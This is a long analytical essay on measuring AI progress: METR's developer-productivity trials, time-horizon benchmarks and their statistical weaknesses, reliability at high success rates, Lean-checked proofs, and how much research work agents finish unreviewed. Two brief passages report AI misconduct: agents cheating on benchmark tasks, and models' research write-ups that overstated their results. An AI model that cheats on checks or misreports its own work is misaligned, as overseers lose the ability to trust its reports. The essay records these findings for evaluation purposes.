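All these claims assume that people can tell how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's test of this assumption in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random for each task whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the best tools of the time.

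For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results come to this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI slowed the programmers down by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. More surprisingly, the second row shows that after weeks of timing themselves, they still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes in two hours with AI never learns that the task would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it.

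The slowdown applied to a narrow group of programmers who knew their projects extremely well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. The trial tested tools that were soon out of date, so it doesn't prove that AI fails to help good programmers in general.

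### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and published the results in February (METR 2026). The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers lost less money by refusing. Working time had also become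 hard to measure, since people worked on something else while an agent was busy.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This supports METR's suspicion, because programmers were most likely to hold back those tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

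So METR (2026) went back to asking people, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The survey distinguished between speed and value. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but adds little value if the project hardly needed the dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

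Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered.

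Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of another self-assessment. In March 2026 the median of 130 research staff estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this would mean for a researcher's whole output. In the simplest version of his model,

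gain in output = (gain in code)^(share of time that coding used to take)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. Output grows much less than code because research also needs thinking, planning and experiments, which the model assumes AI has not sped up. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the real gain in code is 4.4 times and the gain in output about 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times. This suggests that Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help but, unlike the programmers of 2025, were right that it made them faster. However, some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and any speedup in the rest of the work would bring the gain closer to four.

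Evidence from other companies is mixed. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software automatically. Activity on the service rose 59%, but for the median team, changes to the main version of its software fell 7%. A few very active teams could account for most of the rise. Programmers on other teams might feel highly productive while their team delivers slightly less.

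### Do incentives explain the errors?

The executives had incentives to predict fast progress. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg repeated his claim about the mid-level engineer to investors in the same month he announced plans to spend as much as $65 billion. Altman announced the research intern on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. Amodei also argued at the think tank for controls on AI chip exports to China, which matter more if powerful AI is close. Bold forecasts presumably help with hiring too, since ambitious researchers want to work where they expect a breakthrough.

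However, these incentives don't all push in the same direction. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman and Amodei had both softened their statements about AI wiping out jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down when OpenAI announced its research intern (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If the desire for money can explain both making a bold statement and withdrawing it, it doesn't help much in predicting which forecasts will be wrong.

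METR's first trial is a better test. The economists who forecast its result were mostly academics and doctoral students with no AI product to sell, and METR gave them an incentive to be accurate. Their forecasts were as far off as those of the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. The programmers misjudged their own work even after finishing it. People can therefore make errors this large without any commercial motive, although the trial doesn't rule out that such motives make errors larger.

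Incentives probably matter more after a deadline has passed, when forecasters judge their own predictions. Redwood Research objected less to Amodei's forecast than to his calling it "absolutely true". It read his words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, so being wrong once is no disgrace. Simon and Kurzweil also graded their own forecasts generously. Companies tend to be more careful in formal documents, where colleagues check the claims. In its report, Anthropic gives the lower figure of 80% and says that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

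### Failed sceptics and missing hits

Sceptics have also made bad forecasts. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" that had turned to AI because it didn't know how to grow. Luu compares this claim with Meta's accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron gave no date, so his forecast can't yet be ruled out. Rodney Brooks, whose robotaxi forecasts were much more accurate than the carmakers', predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and the boom in language models followed.

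Keenable's longer list of missed deadlines has 44 predictions by 30 people, and only two, Brooks's and one by Dreyfus about chess, were too pessimistic. The list doesn't show that forecasts of fast progress usually fail, or that sceptics are usually right, because it leaves out every forecast that came true, as its compilers make clear. Forty-four failures is a terrible record if the 30 people made 60 dated forecasts between them, but if they made 440, they were right nine times in ten. Sceptics also have fewer chances to appear on such a list, because a prediction that something will never work has no deadline to miss.

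A list restricted to failures can include even a forecaster whose original prediction was right. The chess master David Levy won his 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, but he is on the list because he later extended the bet and lost.

A forecaster's success rate is meaningful only if it counts every forecast on a list fixed before the results are in. Brooks keeps such a list, and so does Rob Toews, an investor at Radical Ventures, who published ten predictions for 2025 and graded all of them at the end of the year. *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) begins with a wrong prediction, that Meta would start charging for its Llama models. Toews graded his own predictions, but the whole list is public, so anyone can regrade them.

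## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can finish, 2025 to 2026

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the experts. For AI agents, forecasters usually extend the trend in METR's measurement of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin in Transformer.

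In November 2026 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about a work week. That failure rate is too high to leave the work unchecked, so trust depends on the length of task at which a model almost never fails, which is much shorter. METR doesn't measure that length, and estimates based on its published figures depend heavily on assumptions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

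METR begins with tasks that a program can mark. For most of 2026 it used 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of its researchers describes a few in a podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). The easiest, such as picking which of several files probably contains a password, take a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an expert a few minutes. In one of the hardest, which takes about eight hours, an engineer has to work out how part of a neural network has been scrambled and repair it.

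METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. This gives a single slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

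Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts where the agent cheated.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a human time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β to match that model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the result is an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve. The same formula, rearranged, gives the length of task for any success rate:

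t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted at the time that the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures correspond to a β of about 0.8.

These task lengths measure how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

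Human time is an odd measure of difficulty. Filan objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave specialist knowledge out of the measure. Models could already solve olympiad problems that nearly everyone fails, yet they struggled with longer tasks that most people can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

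### From a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some of its later estimates are below, with GPT-4's for comparison.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
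| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is higher here than the original 2 hours 17 minutes because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 was 89 days. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

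Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement, and that models remained weaker on the open-ended tasks than at coding. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

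A rough check supports that pace. Going from one hour in March 2025 to forty in November 2026 takes 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months. Growth was already about this fast in 2025. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months.

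Anyone who extended METR's original trend therefore underestimated progress. At seven months per doubling, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about seven hours. The study also projected a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, for 2030. Kwa thought in January that this projection had done well, but at the current pace models would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, about three years early.

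Forecasts of faster growth could be wrong too. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, a commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the scenario and couldn't see how any model would manage eight times that horizon within the year. None did, but in May 2026 METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's figure, though on the revised tasks. The scenario was several months early, but a model came close to the level the commenter doubted within a few months of the year's end.

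### From 50% to 99%

A law firm that can accept errors in 1% of its unchecked contract summaries needs to know the 99% horizon. As an illustration, take a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 40 hours, and assume first that Ord's constant-risk model (also called a constant hazard) holds, so that every hour of a task is equally risky. The chance of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/40), and the 99% horizon is

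t = 40 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes

By this standard, a model with an even chance of finishing a week's work could be trusted with tasks of about 35 minutes. Reaching 40 hours would require a 69-fold increase, or about six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until September 2028.

Suppose instead that success falls off with task length the way it did for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. By METR's formula, the 99% horizon would then be 1/281 of the 50% horizon, or eight and a half minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Raising the 99% horizon to 40 hours would take about eight more doublings, or 29 months, until April 2029.

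| Success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 98% | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

There is little evidence that either curve is accurate at 99%. Ord himself has abandoned the constant-risk model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-risk curve with METR's on a set of mathematical problems and found that the two ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Data on moderately difficult tasks therefore provide little evidence about which curve is better.

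GPT-5's curve is unreliable for another reason. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), points out that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve allows for almost no failures on such tasks, so a handful of them flattens the whole fitted curve. Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

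Barry found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. If GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 50 minutes instead of 25, the same calculation would give our 40-hour model a 99% horizon of 85 minutes, and it would need only five doublings, or 17 months. With the curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6, which is much flatter than GPT-5's, the 99% horizon would be about one minute, and the model would need eleven doublings, or 40 months. Barry's fit predicted unseen results best when it used the same slope for every model, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in that fit was close to GPT-5's. I therefore take 29 months only as a reasonable middle figure.

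These dates assume that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have risen at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since both numbers come from one curve with only two adjustable parameters, and Kwa warns that they are not fully independent. The dates depend just as much on how fast the horizon doubles. If each doubling took seven months again, the waits of 22 and 29 months would become 43 and 57.

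Requiring a 99% success rate may be too strict. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, argues that METR's figures probably understate progress towards human level because METR requires the same success rate at every task length, whereas people also fail more often at long tasks. Barry mentions research suggesting that people get even trivial tasks wrong between 1 time in 200 and 1 in 100. Few employees could finish a week-long project with only a 1% chance of a serious mistake, which is one reason firms review work. A model could match a good employee at 40-hour tasks well before it reached 99%, but that would justify giving it the employee's job with the same reviews, not removing the reviews.

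### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number of tasks for showing that a failure rate is below 1%. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks, spread over lengths from a second to about 30 hours.

The tasks would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of them were broken and impossible to pass, even a flawless model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. Many would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably. And if the tasks were too alike, they could miss the one kind that the agent fails at in actual use.

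Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. For such work, a longer 50% horizon doesn't reduce human labour in proportion. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

Agents also tend to fail on the same tasks every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent.

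Running the agent again therefore often doesn't help, but users who know which tasks are safe can give it much longer ones than the 99% horizon suggests. METR's figures don't show which tasks are safe, and neither does the agent's own confidence unless somebody has checked it against results.

### How far off the horizons could be

METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to make such measurements more reliable, but a horizon of a work week is still a rough figure.

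The wide intervals reflect real uncertainty. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. When Barry left out the tasks METR had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate.

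Witkin, in comments that Transformer published, objects that researchers guess many of the human completion times instead of measuring them. In Barry's analysis, about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones with overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this would lower the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25 to 40%, though Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

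METR also thinks its times overstate how long tasks would take people who already know a project. Its contractors start each task without that knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

METR makes its horizons too short by ignoring the attempts in which people failed. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR hired happened to be faster or slower than average by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

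Errors of this size have a fairly small effect on predicted dates. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date moves one doubling later, or 3.6 months. Even an error of a factor of ten shifts the dates by only 12 months.

### How far off the pace could be

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, published nine days after the November update, the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how human times were treated.

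The exception is an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and true progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. One of Kwa's colleagues raised a related worry, that most of the long tasks have only estimated times. If the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true time while those for hour-long tasks are right, the horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since March 2025, not every 3.8. That is still much faster than the original trend.

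Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can finish may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data in October 2026 without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted unseen results better than METR's, and the improvement came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

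This changes the account of past growth more than the forecast. Some of the growth in the GPT-4 era took little real improvement, because models were crossing a flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length. The growth since early 2025 came on the steeper part, so the flat stretch can't explain why the trend sped up. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the data. Another flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons grow rapidly with little real improvement, and a steep one would make progress seem to stall.

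*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) takes this further and argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability. That is a good objection to claims such as "AI is improving exponentially". It is a weaker objection to forecasts of which tasks AI can do, because someone who wants to hand over a 40-hour job cares whether the AI can do it, not how much its ability has grown.

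Past data also don't determine the future shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the results. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, where changing the one number that controls how quickly the doublings speed up can move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

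### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly stated aims and results that take judgement to assess. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of only checking whether it passed the automatic tests.

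Developers also train their models on problems that a program can mark, so this kind of test probably overestimates the models' ability. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, a task marked this way would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training material, which is hard to achieve. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. OpenAI built one of its tests from paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should reflect how long it takes, but it had no relation to a model's chance of success, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

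METR replies that other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points. Witkin rejects this as independent support because the tests in those fields also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and developers tune their models for them too. He is right that the errors could be shared. But errors that stayed the same from year to year would affect the level and not the growth, so he would have to show that they have been getting worse, which heavier tuning could cause.

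Time horizons differ widely between fields. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models processed images poorly. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If the gap for screen work were still that wide, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes in screen work. Reaching 40 hours there would take between five and seven doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the current pace, and reaching 99% reliability would take longer.

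## How far expert work is delegated without review in late 2026

In mathematics, people already accept an AI's expert-level work without reading it if a computer has checked it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science. The release included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

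The hypothesis is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. With n variables there are 2^n choices, or about 10^30 for a hundred variables. Researchers knew methods that were faster than trying every choice, but the number of steps still grew like 2^(δn), where δ is a fixed number above zero. The hypothesis was that no method could reduce δ to zero.

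Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October without human input.

### Why the author of a checked proof doesn't matter

An ordinary mathematical paper leaves out steps its author considers obvious, and referees rely partly on the author's reputation to decide which gaps to check. A Lean proof has to include every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step. The kernel rejects a wrong step regardless of how careful or honest the author was, and whether the author was a person or a language model.

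Readers still have to trust the kernel. But thousands of proofs use the same one, so people tend to find its errors, and programmers have written independent checkers to compare it with. Readers also need to know which axioms a proof uses, which Lean can list, because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an axiom unnoticed.

Lean checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose the Lean version of the hypothesis had measured the size of a problem by the number of characters in it instead of the number of variables. Variables need longer names as their number grows, so the text grows faster than the number of variables. Trying every choice would then count as faster than exponential, and Lean would accept a correct proof of something everybody knew. A definition that let a computer multiply numbers of any size in a single step would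 also undermine the result, because computer scientists have known since the 1970s that such an imaginary machine could solve 3-SAT quickly.

People can rule out these mistakes by reading the definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. That was relatively easy here because specialists had long agreed on what the hypothesis says. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so they soon understood the argument as well. Checking the definitions would be harder with a new theory, where someone has to judge whether unfamiliar definitions capture the intended idea.

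Programmers can prove software correct in the same way, but they need an exact statement of what the software should do. One sentence is enough for a program that sorts a list, but nobody has ever written down everything a hospital's staff expect of its booking system. An AI could therefore prove that its code meets a written specification that leaves out something important.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

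Most of the work at an AI company has no such checker. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of the share of research tasks its agents complete without human help. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depends on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for signs that a model's training has gone wrong) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

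Researchers are nevertheless using agents more. By the November report, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day, nearly four times as much as in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

People can use an agent heavily while trusting it very little, because trying it can save time even if it usually fails. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the engineer saves 45 minutes of work on average and spends 20 on checking, a net gain of 25 minutes per task. The gain disappears if checking takes 45 minutes. If failed attempts are useless, trying the agent saves time when checking takes less than the task's length multiplied by the chance of success. At a 46% success rate, the engineer could spend up to 83 minutes checking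 a three-hour task before losing time.

OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks in which nobody had to step in, but someone may still have read the result before using it. The share that agents completed and nobody reviewed is therefore at most 46%, and probably much lower.

The method may also make the agents look better than they are. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classify the outcomes and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If the November estimates were made the same way, they mostly cover tasks where success is easy to recognise, and agents tend to do better on those.

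The clearest case of delegation at OpenAI is technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who gets bad advice soon finds out, because the experiment still doesn't run. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to release a system.

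### Company data against the benchmark trend

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the forecasts based on METR's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark results would predict for the same companies' models. At 80% success, the predicted length was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. His figures imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

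OpenAI's published percentages lead to a similar result. One can fit METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

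This shows that Naam's figure doesn't depend on a quirk of his method, but it isn't independent support because it uses some of the same data. The last row is the weakest, because it extends a curve well beyond the two points that determine it. If it is roughly right, the task length at 50% success doubled every five months while the length at 80% hardly changed, so agents became much more useful to people who check their work but only a little more trustworthy for unreviewed work.

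One of the objections Naam answers in an addendum is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the necessary data don't exist, whereas METR removes impossible tasks when it can. This probably explains only part of the gap. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would roughly double the October horizon at 80% success, to 34 minutes. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 77 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about sevenfold.

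Another objection is that Naam estimated his benchmark horizons from the ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. METR did not measure them, and the conversion adds error. If METR's own horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, allowing for that and for 15% of tasks being impossible would also shrink the gap to about sevenfold.

Another common reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has published less. This could matter for forecasts about the whole industry, but it can't explain the gaps he found, because he compared OpenAI's and Google's work with results for their own models.

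His claim about slow growth is more doubtful. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks in each time band got harder in ways not reflected in the time estimates, the percentages understate how fast agents improved. Errors in the time estimates would also make agents look less reliable on short tasks than they are, because some tasks labelled as ten minutes really take an hour.

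METR's charts may still be right about the tasks METR tests despite a 33-fold gap, but it is a mistake to read them as forecasts for ordinary work. METR had warned in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Its *Research Update* (2025) had also pointed out that a program can't easily judge something like the quality of documentation. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of 18 months, or longer if horizons grow more slowly at work than on tests.

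### Research that takes judgement

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a new way to train AI. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent such a method.

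This was a demanding standard, because people publish the methods that worked, and most researchers who set out to match a recent success would fail too. A comparison with typical researchers given the same problem and budget would be fairer.

The models' write-ups overstated what the models had achieved, which is the more worrying result for trust. A manager with only the write-up would have had to repeat some of the experiments to discover this. An accurate report of a 2% gain would have been disappointing, but the manager could have relied on it.

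*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Those researchers knew the questions better than anyone, although they may have preferred their own approach. Two rejections are also very little evidence about how often such work would fail, because even an agent with a true acceptance rate of 78% would be rejected twice in a row about one time in twenty. The study is more useful for showing where the difficulty lay, since the agents could build and run the experiments but did not produce research that the people who had posed the questions would accept.

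METR (2026) found something similar when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

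METR has since made judgement a larger part of its testing. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks. One, which has a clear score, is to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. Another uses a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated for quality. Models have so far rated such arguments less well than people.

METR's November update (Kinniment et al.) covers a task in which models design new tests of AI and METR's researchers assess the designs. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America quotes both ratings but also says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it describes real progress, though an expert still needs to read each design.

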